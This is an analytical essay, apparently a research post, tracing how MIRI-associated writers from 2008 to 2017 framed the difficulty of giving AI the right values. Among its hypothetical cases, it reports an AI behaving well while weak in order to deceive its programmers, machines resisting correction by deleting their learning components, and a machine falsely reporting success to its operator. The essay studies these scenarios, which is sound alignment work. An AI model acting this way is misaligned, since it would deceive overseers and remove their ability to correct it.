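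Near the end, he grants Hibbard an AI whose concept of a smile agrees with Hibbard's on every human face. While the AI is weak, it behaves well, because it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it rips off your face, wires it into a permanent smile and starts making copies. The AI has the right concept of a smile and pursues it faithfully, but smiles were the wrong thing to ask for. An early commenter on *Magical Categories* noticed that the programmers' few smiles would matter little to such an AI compared with the smiles it could get by copying. Its real reason for behaving well would be to trick them, perhaps by claiming to have grasped the morality behind their training, which would require understanding them very well.

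The book chapter, however, suggests that the builders fail to instil the right goal. In it, Yudkowsky distinguishes philosophical failure, in which the builders choose the wrong target, from technical failure, in which their system doesn't do what they think it will outside the conditions they tested. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes him using the smiles case to illustrate technical failure. His AI works well in development but becomes catastrophic once it is smarter than its programmers. In this case the builders aimed at human happiness and the machine ended up with another goal, much like the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. But Yudkowsky attributes this to training examples that never conveyed the right goal. He doesn't describe a machine that received a correct goal and failed to adopt it.

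The diagnoses are hard to separate because of how he thought an AI would work. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, from June 2008, he rejects the picture of a selfish AI with an extra conscience module that overrules its natural impulses. "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI," he writes. If so, the smile recogniser itself determines what the AI pursues, and getting it right would mean specifying and instilling the goal at once.

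Yudkowsky's mockery of Hibbard also bears directly on Barnett's argument. He sarcastically suggests showing a neural network a few examples of good and bad, then connecting it to a machine that maximises expected utility, after which "you're done!" This is close to the arrangement Barnett had in mind fifteen years later, with GPT-4's successors as the classifier. In 2008 Yudkowsky objected that the classifier would go wrong on cases unlike its training data, and that its makers might have chosen a poor category. He didn't object that connecting the classifier to the maximiser was the difficult part. He also didn't say what would happen if somebody had a classifier for "good" that stayed accurate in every strange case, which is the case that would distinguish between the present readings.

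In 2004 Hibbard tried to improve the target by proposing that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and happiness should reinforce everything else. Yudkowsky replied that even if this worked, the machine would mass-produce whatever it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The reply holds only if the machine's concept of agreement is as exploitable as its concept of a smile. How exploitable a learned model of agreement is under optimization pressure is an empirical question, and in 2008 Yudkowsky could only assert an answer.

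### Minds that lack one value

*Magical Categories* is about a plan for building an AI. In *Value is Fragile*, published five months later, Yudkowsky responds to people who would be content to leave the future unguided because they trust that whatever minds come after us will find something worthwhile to do. He argues that any future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". By metamorals he means the standards people use when they revise their morals.

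Besides the mind without boredom, Yudkowsky imagines one that wants the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

None of the minds Yudkowsky describes here fails because it is ignorant. He considers the objection that a superintelligence would notice that its utility function was wrong and rewrite it. He answers that the standard by which it is wrong exists only in human brains, so a mind with other goals has no reason to apply it. His main example is boredom. Any efficient agent explores while exploring is worthwhile, then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Evolution happened to make humans want novelty for its own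 sake, and most possible minds would lack this desire.

Of the early essays, this one best fits the reading that the argument was only about motivation. In it, no builder states a wish badly, and knowledge doesn't prevent the bad outcome. Yudkowsky also uses "specification" in an unusual sense. When he describes a mind that contains "almost the whole specification of human value", he means what is in the mind, not a document that programmers wrote. So uses of "specify" in these texts may not be evidence that the argument was about the difficulty of writing values down.

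But *Value is Fragile* tells us little about which task he thought was hard, because he advises us not to let go of the steering wheel and doesn't discuss how to build anything. "Detailed" inheritance suggests that a lot of information has to be transferred, and "reliable" suggests that it has to be transferred successfully and then preserved, but he doesn't compare how hard the two are. He also says that the defence of his thesis relies on three-quarters of his earlier posts, so the essay states the conclusion without most of the argument.

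Two years later, Yudkowsky turned the material into a conference paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which contains six pages of a longer paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He starts with how people usually respond to the problem. They offer a simple design that supposedly suffices, or say that constraining our creations is undesirable or unnecessary. He thinks Friendly AI is "solvable, but not simply or trivially so", and recommends "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a starting point for further refinement and reflection.

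A machine could learn human values without inheriting them. Yudkowsky recommends both, which at least suggests that the machine has to receive information about human values and adopt those values as its own. He doesn't suggest that either part is easy. As in 2008, he is arguing against simple designs, which can fail because they leave something out or because the machine never adopts what they include.

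His colleagues read the paper as being about specification. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Anna Salamon cited it for the claim that "specifying what humans value may be extraordinarily difficult", given how complex and fragile human preferences are. Hibbard quotes the sentence as an issue worth discussing in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Muehlhauser and Salamon may have cited the paper loosely or misread it, but they were presenting the institute's position to outsiders, more than a decade before anyone had a stake in the answer.

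### The literal-minded genie

The plainest statement that values are hard to specify comes from Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), not from Yudkowsky. The paper describes a proposal to program an AI's goals to match ours before it becomes too powerful to control, and adds that "it is difficult to specify what we want". Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an unstoppable genie that gives you fifty years to supply a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. If you miss the deadline, it adopts the first coherent moral theory anybody gives it. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly what people tell it.

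They then consider what such a machine would do if its goal came from various moral theories. A machine told to maximise pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds that each repeat one blissful experience. One told to minimise suffering would find a painless way to kill everyone. One told to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that is easier than building a world that suits their current desires. The machine would look for ways round any rule outside its goals. A rule inside its goals, such as one against harming humans, needs a definition of "harm", and defining harm in terms of pain raises the same problem as telling the machine to maximise pleasure.

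Muehlhauser and Helm give the genie a property they call literalness, meaning that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". This could easily describe a machine that can't understand anything vaguer, and of the early texts, theirs comes closest to the view that Yudkowsky says he never held. But they then claim that common sense won't guide what the machine *pursues*, and they expect it to get around the intentions behind our rules in ways we can't imagine. A machine could do that without knowing our intentions, though knowing them would help. They don't say clearly that the machine would understand what we meant and still not do it.

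Their case for the difficulty also differs from Yudkowsky's, because much of it rests on evidence that people don't know their own values. In one experiment they describe, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most of the men didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. Other studies found that the smell of fresh bread or a faint bad odour shifts people's moral judgements. If people don't know their own values, the man with the Outcome Pump has a further problem, since he may not know what he wants even when he has time to think.

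Muehlhauser and Helm also retell the tank story, but they take it from another source, and in their version the tanks are the ones in sunshine. They conclude that a goal system must be explicit to be safe. This supports Barnett's claim that MIRI's authors wanted an explicit function, but it doesn't obviously support his claim that GPT-4 supplies one. Muehlhauser and Helm were warning against neural networks that generalise from examples in ways nobody can inspect, and GPT-4 is such a network.

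Their remedy is to aim at the values people would have if they knew more and could shape their own desires, an approach that includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They hope such values would be simpler and easier to specify than our present ones. Most of the research they propose is about finding out what those values are. For example, they suggest that the brain's system for deliberate planning may contain something like a consistent utility function, hidden by cruder habits, which neuroscientists might extract. One question they leave for later is how to put the extrapolated values into a machine's goal system, and whether the machine would keep them as it improved itself. They present the difficulty of specifying values as only one of several problems, but it is the one they wrote about.

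### Complexity as a premise

In May 2013, Yudkowsky set out the whole argument on MIRI's blog in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The theses are that a smart enough AI could rapidly improve itself, that a very intelligent AI could have almost any preferences, that most goals would give an AI reason to acquire resources, that value is complex, and that value is fragile. Complexity is one premise in this argument and doesn't by itself imply that anything will go wrong.

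He says human preferences remain complex even after people have reflected on them as far as they can. This conflicts with Muehlhauser and Helm's hope that reflection would simplify them. It also strengthens the thesis, because nobody can reject it by saying that our real values are the few simple principles we'd reach through reflection.

He first uses complexity to say something about chance. A superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we'd find worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to hit on a preference for a diverse civilisation of beings with interesting lives. If describing such a preference takes $K$ bits, the chance of producing it by tossing coins is roughly

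$$2^{-K}$$

which for a mere 1,000 bits is about one in $10^{301}$. This concerns what an AI will want, and it would hold even if somebody had human values written out on a disk, as long as nobody put them into the machine. So complexity can make motivation difficult without making specification difficult, which is how MIRI's authors now describe the argument. The weakness is that nobody builds an AI by tossing coins. Training a system on human writing or human approval favours some goals over others, and the calculation gives no idea by how much.

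Yudkowsky then draws two conclusions, which he calls lemmas, about building such a machine. One is that giving a self-improving AI a collection of good-sounding goals will end badly. An AI told to make people happy will turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. He proposes to deal with complexity and fragility through indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for an AI that works out the right thing to do, for example by modelling how people make decisions and then idealising the result. This assumes that the machine can learn an enormous amount about human values. But it doesn't make specification trivial, since somebody still has to say which idealisation the machine should carry out.

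The other lemma is that Friendly AI involves a large but limited extra difficulty. He writes that it takes "a lot of work and cleverness to get the goal system right" and, "probably more importantly", that the rest of the AI must be built cleanly enough for its goals to survive a billion rounds of self-modification. An AI that rewrote itself by something like simulated evolution might become very powerful without preserving any goals.

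In a single 2013 post, Yudkowsky names two separate difficulties, getting an AI's goals right and keeping them, and tentatively ranks the second above the first. This is hard to reconcile with either the claim that MIRI thought the right function would be enough or the claim that specifying values was never a serious part of the problem. He also lists indirect normativity and stable self-improvement as the areas that need work, and says researchers couldn't describe how to do these things even with infinite computing power. He would have had no reason to include indirect normativity there if the only trouble had been getting a machine to care.

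Keeping a goal through self-modification is different from acquiring it, though. The AI he has in mind starts with the goals its programmers gave it and may lose them later.

### What each text names as hard

| Text | What the machine knows | Where the failure enters | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | Nothing; it has no mind | The user states the wish badly | A genie with the user's values |
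| *Magical Categories*, 2008 | Labelled examples at first; later unclear | The examples don't convey the category | Something beyond labelled data and definitions |
| *Value is Fragile*, 2009 | Unstated, and no help | The mind's goals lack a human value | Detailed, reliable inheritance |
| *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, 2011 | Unstated | Designers rely on a simple design | Learning and inheritance of values |
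| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | Enough to defeat our rules | People can't state their values precisely | Extrapolated values |
| MIRI's *Five theses*, 2013 | Enough to model human decisions | Builders choose poor goals, or the AI loses good ones | Indirect normativity and stable self-improvement |

None of these authors says that the hard task for a superintelligence is *knowing* human values. The closest example is the smile recogniser, but its concept comes from machines less intelligent than people. In the stories of the Pump and the genie, the difficulty is specifying values, which is also the larger part of the difficulty in *Magical Categories*. *Value is Fragile* is about what a mind's goals contain, regardless of who put them there. Instilling values appears as a separate difficulty only in Muehlhauser and Helm's list of open questions and, much more prominently, in *Five theses*,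 where it mostly means getting the AI to keep a goal it already has.

Much of the remaining ambiguity comes from phrases like "get the goal system right" and "writing the utility function", which can cover both finding out what to write and making the machine act on it. Readers in 2013 did not have to choose between these two meanings.

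## How the argument was defended before language models, 2012 to 2014

Readers may reasonably suspect hindsight when someone says in 2023 that he always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but they have no such reason to doubt a statement from 2013, a decade before GPT-4. By then several critics had objected that an AI clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to know what its makers meant. Defenders of MIRI's argument had to say whether the AIs in their stories didn't know what their makers meant or didn't care, and they said the AIs didn't care. But the critics were mostly asking what an AI would know, so the defenders had less reason to discuss how hard it is to specify human values, which is what Barnett disputes.

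### A superintelligence would know what we meant

In a September 2013 essay, Bensinger quotes an objector who poses a dilemma. If the AI doesn't know that you want it to make paperclips without killing anyone, the scenario is unrealistic, because a superintelligence has to know that. If it does know, you can program it to make paperclips in the way you mean. The second half is more interesting because it proposes a way to specify values, using the machine's own understanding in place of a description.

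Alexander Kruel, a blogger and persistent critic of MIRI, based his argument on ordinary software. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would have lost if it had burst into song or got stuck on a question. Kruel argued that to build an AI that could take over the world, engineers would have to become very good at predicting what software will do, or at spotting errors. He thought that people with that much skill wouldn't miss a fault that made the machine kill everybody to calculate 1+1.

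One reply was that, if so, nobody will build a superintelligence before solving the problem of making it friendly, so work on that problem is still needed. A better reply is that engineers can't see every fault in advance. They would notice a singing Watson in rehearsal, but an AI that behaves well only while it is weak, like the smile-seeking one in Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, would pass the tests that were meant to reveal its faults.

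### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, thought the scenarios were self-contradictory. In a passage that Bensinger quotes, he says that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be confused about most other things, including which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, and so would never have become powerful.

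Loosemore developed the charge in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), and posted another version to LessWrong as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. The Nanny is an AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore points out that such an AI must know a lot about its own limits. Its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and its engineers may keep changing its reasoning engine, with unexpected effects. It also has to cut searches short, and the answer can depend on where it stops. It therefore knows that a long chain of reasoning can reach an absurd conclusion.

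Now its programmers tell it that the drip plan is such a case. The story works only if the machine replies "I don't care." Loosemore says that it would then be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they can be wrong, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks Muehlhauser and Helm state it openly when they give their genie the property of literalness. He insists that he expects the machine only to be consistent, not to share human morals, and he predicts that a real machine of this kind would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more account of context.

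A LessWrong comment, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, gives the standard answer on Yudkowsky's behalf. The AI understands its programmers' protests and learns that they regard its goal as a mistake. This doesn't change what it does, because they didn't program it to want what they intended. The comment is a second-hand account, but it removes the contradiction, because "my programmers didn't want this" and "this plan scores highest" can both be true, and a machine fully aware of its fallibility can believe both.

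Loosemore replied to critics that the problem was what happens when an AI *knows* its goals are rigidly written, rather than rigid goals as such. But, as Yudkowsky had argued in *Value is Fragile*, a machine has no reason to judge its goals by a standard it doesn't share.

Loosemore's objection is stronger against the logical AIs he describes, whose goals are statements in the same form as their beliefs. If the goal contains the word "happiness", and the machine keeps learning what "happiness" means, then finding out that it doesn't include compulsory drips ought to change what the machine pursues. But if the goal is a fixed piece of code labeled "happiness", learning more about the word won't change what the machine pursues. The standard answer assumes the goal is fixed code. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect this, as his story of a smile detector shows, but it is an assumption about how engineers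 will build the machine, and intelligence alone doesn't imply it.

#### Do what I mean

The two men also disagreed about a safeguard in which an AI checks its code against what its programmers meant. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky said this would be an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI with the goal of maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code might best achieve it by rewiring their brains. He said one can write code for the instruction "Do What I Mean", but "it is possible to mess up that code as well."

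Loosemore found it odd that an AI required to check with its programmers before acting would rewire them before asking. His objection applies to an AI with a rule to ask first. Yudkowsky's AI has a different rule, to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, and rewiring them obeys it. The whole disagreement is about how the check is worded. In 2011, then, Yudkowsky already expected people to propose using the AI's understanding of their intentions, and he answered that they might specify this use badly. That is a difficulty of specification, though a smaller one than writing out all of human value.

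### The seed and the genie

Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* opens with a man who wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that this disaster is impossible, because a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help him, and nobody made it hate him. Bensinger says the man has overlooked the possibility of a genie that understands the wish perfectly but doesn't care what he meant by it.

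Most of the essay explains how such a genie could come about. Bensinger distinguishes the superintelligence from the *seed AI*, the much weaker program that people write and that then improves itself. The programmers have to give the seed its goals when neither they nor it understands human values well, and the superintelligence that could tell them what to write doesn't exist yet. In the notation for an idealised agent, they set the utility function $U$ at the start, while the machine's predictions $P$ go on improving until they include an excellent account of what the programmers wanted. The machine could then replace $U$ with that account, but it scores this action with $U$, as it does every other action, and a successor that pursues something different will usually do worse by $U$.

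To avoid this, programmers could instruct the seed to drop its first values and become friendly once it is intelligent enough to know what that involves. Bensinger replies that they would have to code this instruction into a machine that doesn't yet know what "friendly" means. In practice they would write down signs of friendliness to guide it, and "we lose the world" if one of those signs is slightly wrong.

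He also considers a more general plan, which is to teach the seed what human sentences mean and then tell it to satisfy our preferences. He lists seven problems with this. Meaning may be ten thousand separate problems with no single solution. Programming a machine to fully understand "Be Friendly!" seems to him at least as hard as programming friendliness into it directly, and language might be even messier than ethics. A machine that understands a command also might not carry it out as intended. Most of these problems concern whether anyone could give a machine the necessary understanding early enough. If a weak and harmless machine already understood English, only the doubt about carrying out commands would remain more or less unchanged.

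#### Does the genie care too much?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett says that people misread Bensinger's title as describing a genie that understands a good instruction and disobeys it. Barnett reads Bensinger as warning that the AI will care *too much* about the utility function it was given, and will maximise it exactly, against its makers' intentions.

The essay supports him. Bensinger says that the programmers' "imperfect understanding" of human value goes into the seed AI's utility function and still governs what the superintelligence does long after it understands value better than they did. He also says that if people can't pinpoint friendliness among all the possible utility functions, they can't program an AI to care about it. The AI doesn't care about its programmers' intentions because they failed to specify those intentions as its goal.

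So the essay supports the *motivation only* reading less well than its title suggests. Bensinger treats specifying the right goal and instilling it as practically the same task. He writes that anyone who found the lines of code that make an AI care about its programmers' true intentions would have solved the whole theory of friendliness. He doesn't describe any builders who have a correct, usable function and still can't get the machine to adopt it. Nor does he present two separate difficulties, as Barnett's own thesis requires.

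A critic complained to Barnett that if he is right, the title is misleading, and the argument assumes a hand-written utility function that language models don't have. The critic also thought "doesn't care" should be "might not care". This seems fair, at least about the seed story, because Bensinger shows how an AI could understand its makers and remain indifferent to them, but gives less reason to think that every way of building one would lead to that.

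Bensinger has since criticized his own essay. In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he said that in 2013 he would have agreed that an early AI won't share your values by default, even if it understands them, but that as far as he remembered the essay doesn't say so explicitly. Some of its other points now seemed to him false or confusingly written. He was surprised that he had assumed anyone could give an AI a hand-written utility function. If he had meant that the plan would fail even if they could, he said, he should have emphasized the "even if".

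He added that he wrote the essay soon after he began learning about the risks of superintelligence, and posted it before he had worked at MIRI. Some of MIRI's staff liked it, so he thinks it is some evidence of what the institute believed, but not the best evidence. He thinks he invented the phrase in the title, though not the idea. People who quote the phrase as MIRI's official position in 2013 are therefore quoting a newcomer. The essay is still good evidence that someone whose thinking was close to the institute's drew the distinction in public at the time, and that readers there recognised it.

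### Bostrom on loading values

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider audience. He considers the objection that a superintelligence would surely know what we meant when we asked it to make us happy. Bostrom answers that it may well know, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind when they wrote the code. It would care about their intentions only as a means to its goal, for instance when preparing a treacherous turn.

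Bostrom devotes a later chapter to what he calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get a value into an artificial agent so that the agent pursues it as a final goal. People now often use the term only for instilling values, but Bostrom's chapter also covers specifying them. A programmer who wants to load "happiness" has to define it, then define the terms in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. Timing is also a problem, because a young AI may be unable to represent any value that humans would recognise, and a mature one may be able to resist attempts to change its goals.

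One of his suggestions partly escapes the trap that Bensinger described. Suppose somebody writes down a set of values and seals the paper in an envelope, and the AI's goal is to realise whatever values the paper describes. It doesn't know what they are, but it can gather evidence and improve its guesses. Bostrom gives a formula for such an agent, adapted from work by Daniel Dewey:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{w}P(w\mid E,a)\sum_{u}P(\mathcal V(u)\mid w)\,u(w)$$

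Here $w$ is a way the world might be, $E$ is the AI's evidence, $u$ is a candidate utility function, and $\mathcal V(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the right one. As the AI learns, it gives more weight to better candidates, so its later understanding improves what it pursues. Instead of writing out human values, the programmers have to write $\mathcal V$, the test that picks out the right values, and build a machine that works by this formula. Writing $\mathcal V$ is a much shorter specification task, and building the machine is a matter of instilling values.

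Bostrom mentions that engineers might give an AI the linguistic ability of a normal adult and use that to convey what "morally right" means. He adds that a superintelligence should easily understand our intentions, and that the difficulty would be making sure it wants to follow the values in the way we intended. Of everything written in these years, this comes closest to what MIRI's writers now say they always meant. But Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford rather than one of them, and his book also treats finding a workable definition of the goal as a serious problem.

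### A tool to consult

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed avoiding the problem by not letting the AI act. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why he wouldn't recommend donations to the institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013. He summarised its argument: a powerful AI will maximise a utility function, and that function will be disastrous unless the AI's builders take great care, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible. Karnofsky was an outsider who had talked to many of the institute's supporters, and he took the argument to be largely about getting the function right.

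Karnofsky was more pessimistic about that task than the institute was. He imagined that the institute had built what it believed to be a friendly AI, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for its safety. He put the chance of catastrophe when the AI was switched on at over 90%. He thought that complex plans without feedback usually fail. The formal definition of safety might fail to capture the programmers' values, or it might capture them accurately and the values themselves might prove catastrophic. The AI's model of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings.

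Karnofsky's alternative was what he called a *tool*, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can take, change by adjusting the settings, or ignore. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do most for some parameter $P$, given the data they have. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool shows people the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives that also score well. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions don't include making $P$ large. People could also use a tool to test a utility function safely before putting it into an agent.

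This is an early version of the idea that Barnett would apply to GPT-4, because in both, people question a capable system before anything acts on the world. Karnofsky's tool predicts and scores by a parameter somebody chose. The people reading its report then decide whether the result is good, whereas Barnett leaves that decision to the model. Karnofsky doesn't need anybody to specify human values, as long as the report tells people what they would want to know.

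Muehlhauser, who read a draft, admitted that the institute had not clearly answered Karnofsky's mistaken complaints in writing, including the one about tool AI. He and Yudkowsky published replies that year. In Muehlhauser's summary, they said that tool AI has safety problems of its own, and that friendly AI researchers are supposed to study it and its alternatives as part of their work. This is a sensible answer to a donor, but it doesn't settle whether tool AI would work.

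Bensinger later cited Yudkowsky's reply for a more specific worry. Answering a question responsibly depends on goals that the person asking leaves unstated, and an AI that doesn't already understand and care about human values may misread those goals or give them too little weight. Karnofsky's tool could make this mistake when it writes its report. A plan to cure cancer has more consequences than anyone could read about, so the tool must select a few. To include the ones people would object to, it has to know a good deal about human values and use that knowledge in selecting. This hardly matters for Google Maps, because drivers mostly care about time and distance.

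Neither Yudkowsky's side nor Karnofsky had a working system to test this on. A LessWrong commenter who looked back at the exchange after GPT-3 thought the line between tools and agents had turned out to be "very slippery", and that agency tended to leak into any interesting form of intelligence.

### Too late to be useful

Bensinger and Bostrom both say that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, and nobody defending the argument against Kruel or Loosemore relied on its being confused. MIRI's side therefore did not invent this answer after GPT-4.

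Bensinger's argument does, however, require the seed AI to be ignorant, or at least not yet able to grasp what its programmers mean by "friendly". He feared that people would learn to make "a decent artificial programmer" before "an excellent artificial ethicist". Bostrom similarly worried that an AI might be unable to represent human values while it was still weak enough to correct. The defenders could therefore accept the critics' point that a more advanced AI would understand human values, and reply that this understanding would come too late to help anyone write the AI's goal.

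None of these critics asked what would follow if a machine understood human values early, and people could safely question it for years before anyone built a dangerous one. Karnofsky came closest, but he wanted the tool for its predictions and left the judging to people. Bensinger's essay could support either of two answers, that specifying the goal would then be much easier or that making the machine care was the hard part all along. He also made a claim that later evidence can test. He wrote that it is easy to set up a process that rewards a machine for being smarter, but hard to set up one that rewards it for giving increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas.

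## What the technical papers, reference entries and talks say, 2014 to 2017

From 2014, MIRI's authors wrote more for engineers and academics, and divided alignment into problems that people could work on separately. Most of Barnett's quotations come from these years. They are better evidence than the early essays, because an author who gives two problems different names has at least distinguished between them. But most of the machines in these texts still pursue whatever goal the programmers give them, so it is again hard to tell a problem of specifying values from a problem of instilling them.

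### Learning what to value

In January 2015 MIRI released *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), the last of six reports on its research agenda. Soares imagines a superintelligence whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. It steals resources, spreads robotic laboratories across the biosphere and kidnaps people to experiment on, because nothing in its goal rules these things out. Soares adds that more intelligence wouldn't help. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise work out what its makers intended and have no reason to do it, unless they deliberately built it to pursue their intentions.

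His abstract instead emphasizes specification. In it he warns that a machine will act as programmed, and that the fit between human intentions and their formal specification could be poor. MIRI posted a revision in May 2016, and a later abstract keeps this warning but adds that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. The 2015 introduction had already made that point with the example of contraceptives, so the addition doesn't show a change of mind.

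One sentence in that introduction comes close to Barnett's thesis. Soares writes that to do even simple tasks safely, a superintelligence would have to learn in detail what people value and "be motivated by this knowledge". But the first requirement is to know what people value, and neither side thinks MIRI expected that to be hard for a superintelligence. Readers need the rest of the paper to tell whether Soares also thought it would be hard to turn that knowledge into a usable function.

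Much of the rest is about goals that people write by hand. Soares returns to Hibbard's plan for a machine that seeks signs of human happiness. Hibbard had acknowledged the plan's flaw in 2012. Soares pictures a space whose three axes are the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and how much they matter morally. Nearly everything people have seen lies in one small region, where happy-looking things are about two metres tall and matter a great deal. The plan scores only the number. As an illustration, a thousand tonnes of matter would make about 14,000 adults of 70 kilograms or a billion one-gram puppets, so a machine that maximises the number makes puppets. Soares says the goal contains no information about size or moral worth, so the machine isn't misinterpreting it.

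If the programmers forbid puppets, the machine looks for the nearest route they haven't forbidden. Simple programs already find routes that nobody considered. Soares describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. Working on a real circuit board, the algorithm used the printed tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

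Soares concludes that specifying values by hand is difficult or impossible, and Barnett agrees. They may disagree about how much of the difficulty remains when a machine learns the values instead.

### Diamonds and protons

Soares sketches a machine that builds a model of the world, rates possible outcomes and takes the action that leads to the best-rated one. Labelled examples change the ratings. The machine acts on its ratings by design, so nobody has to make it care about them. The difficulties he raises are about getting the right ratings into the machine and keeping them there.

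Suppose, for instance, that the machine currently gives a high rating to puppets that mimic happiness, and predicts that more training data would lower that rating and leave the world with fewer puppets. That outcome is bad by its present ratings, so it may delete the part of itself that learns from the data. MIRI calls a machine *corrigible* if it doesn't resist correction in this way, and Soares says that no complete proposal for one existed.

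He calls another difficulty *ontology identification*. The programmers want the machine to produce diamond, and they think of the world as made of atoms. They label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. Then the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the tool finds no carbon anywhere. If the machine is 99.999% sure of the new physics, its expected score for an action $a$ becomes

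$$E[U\mid a]=0.99999\times 0+0.00001\times D(a)$$

where $D(a)$ is the amount of diamond that $a$ would produce if carbon atoms were fundamental after all. The first term is the same for every action, so the machine devotes itself to the one chance in 100,000 that its physics is wrong.

One can side with Barnett and call this a failure to specify, because the programmers' definition of diamond stops working when the description of the world changes. But the machine's model of the world already identifies a nucleus with six protons as carbon, and nothing connects this knowledge to its goal. I would say the example fits MIRI's account better, except that the fix is also a better definition. The example does show that complexity isn't the only source of difficulty. Diamond has a short description, and Soares still thought the problem needed new ideas before anyone could formalise a solution.

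### Extracting preferences from a model of a person

Labelled examples also leave gaps that the people who wrote them don't notice. Soares imagines a careful machine that asks about whatever its examples leave unclear. It asks about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. He says a machine with a good model of human beings may already have the data to work out that they care more about brains than wind, but the difficulty would be designing it to use this information in exactly the right way.

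In his proposal, the programmers first mark the part of the machine's world model that represents its operator. They then write explicit rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that part, and add a mechanism that changes the machine's ratings of outcomes to match those preferences. Soares comments that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human is no easy task".

Barnett quotes a later wording of this sentence as evidence that MIRI thought value identification was hard, and replies that GPT-4 is already good at extracting preferences from human data. Bensinger takes extraction to mean connecting part of a model to the AI's goals. On his reading, GPT-4's answers are irrelevant because they show that the model contains the information, but not that anyone can make it the AI's goal.

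The context partly supports each of them. Bensinger can point out that Soares had just granted that the machine might have all the data it needed. A few lines later, Soares also describes a single framework for both extracting preferences and affecting the ratings. He warns that a machine whose ratings depend on its operator may manipulate the operator into wanting something easier, which can happen only if the connection to the machine's goals is already in place.

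However, extraction and the change to the ratings are separate steps in the proposal, and extraction produces something close to what Barnett means by a specification. Soares also attributes the difficulty partly to preferences being complex and often contradictory. He describes an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him, spend the savings on the operator and report that all is well. If the operator trusts the report, he may prefer what he sees in the second case, though he would be horrified by what had happened. A machine that learned only from what pleased him would get his preferences wrong. This problem concerns the content of the goal, and it arises before anyone connects the goal to anything.

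So the sentence covers both tasks, and neither man's reading exhausts it. GPT-4 bears on the extraction, but much less on the word "safely".

### The research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda dates from 2014, and Barnett quotes a 2017 version in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The agenda gives the cancer cure and contraceptives examples in nearly the same words as Soares's paper, so the two texts are hardly independent evidence.

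Soares and Fallenstein say that the effects of even a highly reliable, error-tolerant agent would depend on whether it had appropriate goals. A system that can figure out the intended goals isn't enough, they say, because somebody must also build it to pursue them. They add that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". They conclude that an agent must learn its operators' preferences and act on them, and they call this the value learning problem.

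This passage only partly matches Barnett's description of value identification, though he offers it as a rough match. He needs a function that people can inspect and use, whereas Soares and Fallenstein want an agent that learns the preferences *and acts according to them*. If that is what MIRI meant by the problem, a function that scores outcomes correctly solves at most half of it. But the passage also counts against the claim that the argument was only ever about motivation, because Soares and Fallenstein wouldn't need to say that writing out intentions is close to impossible if they cared only about motivation.

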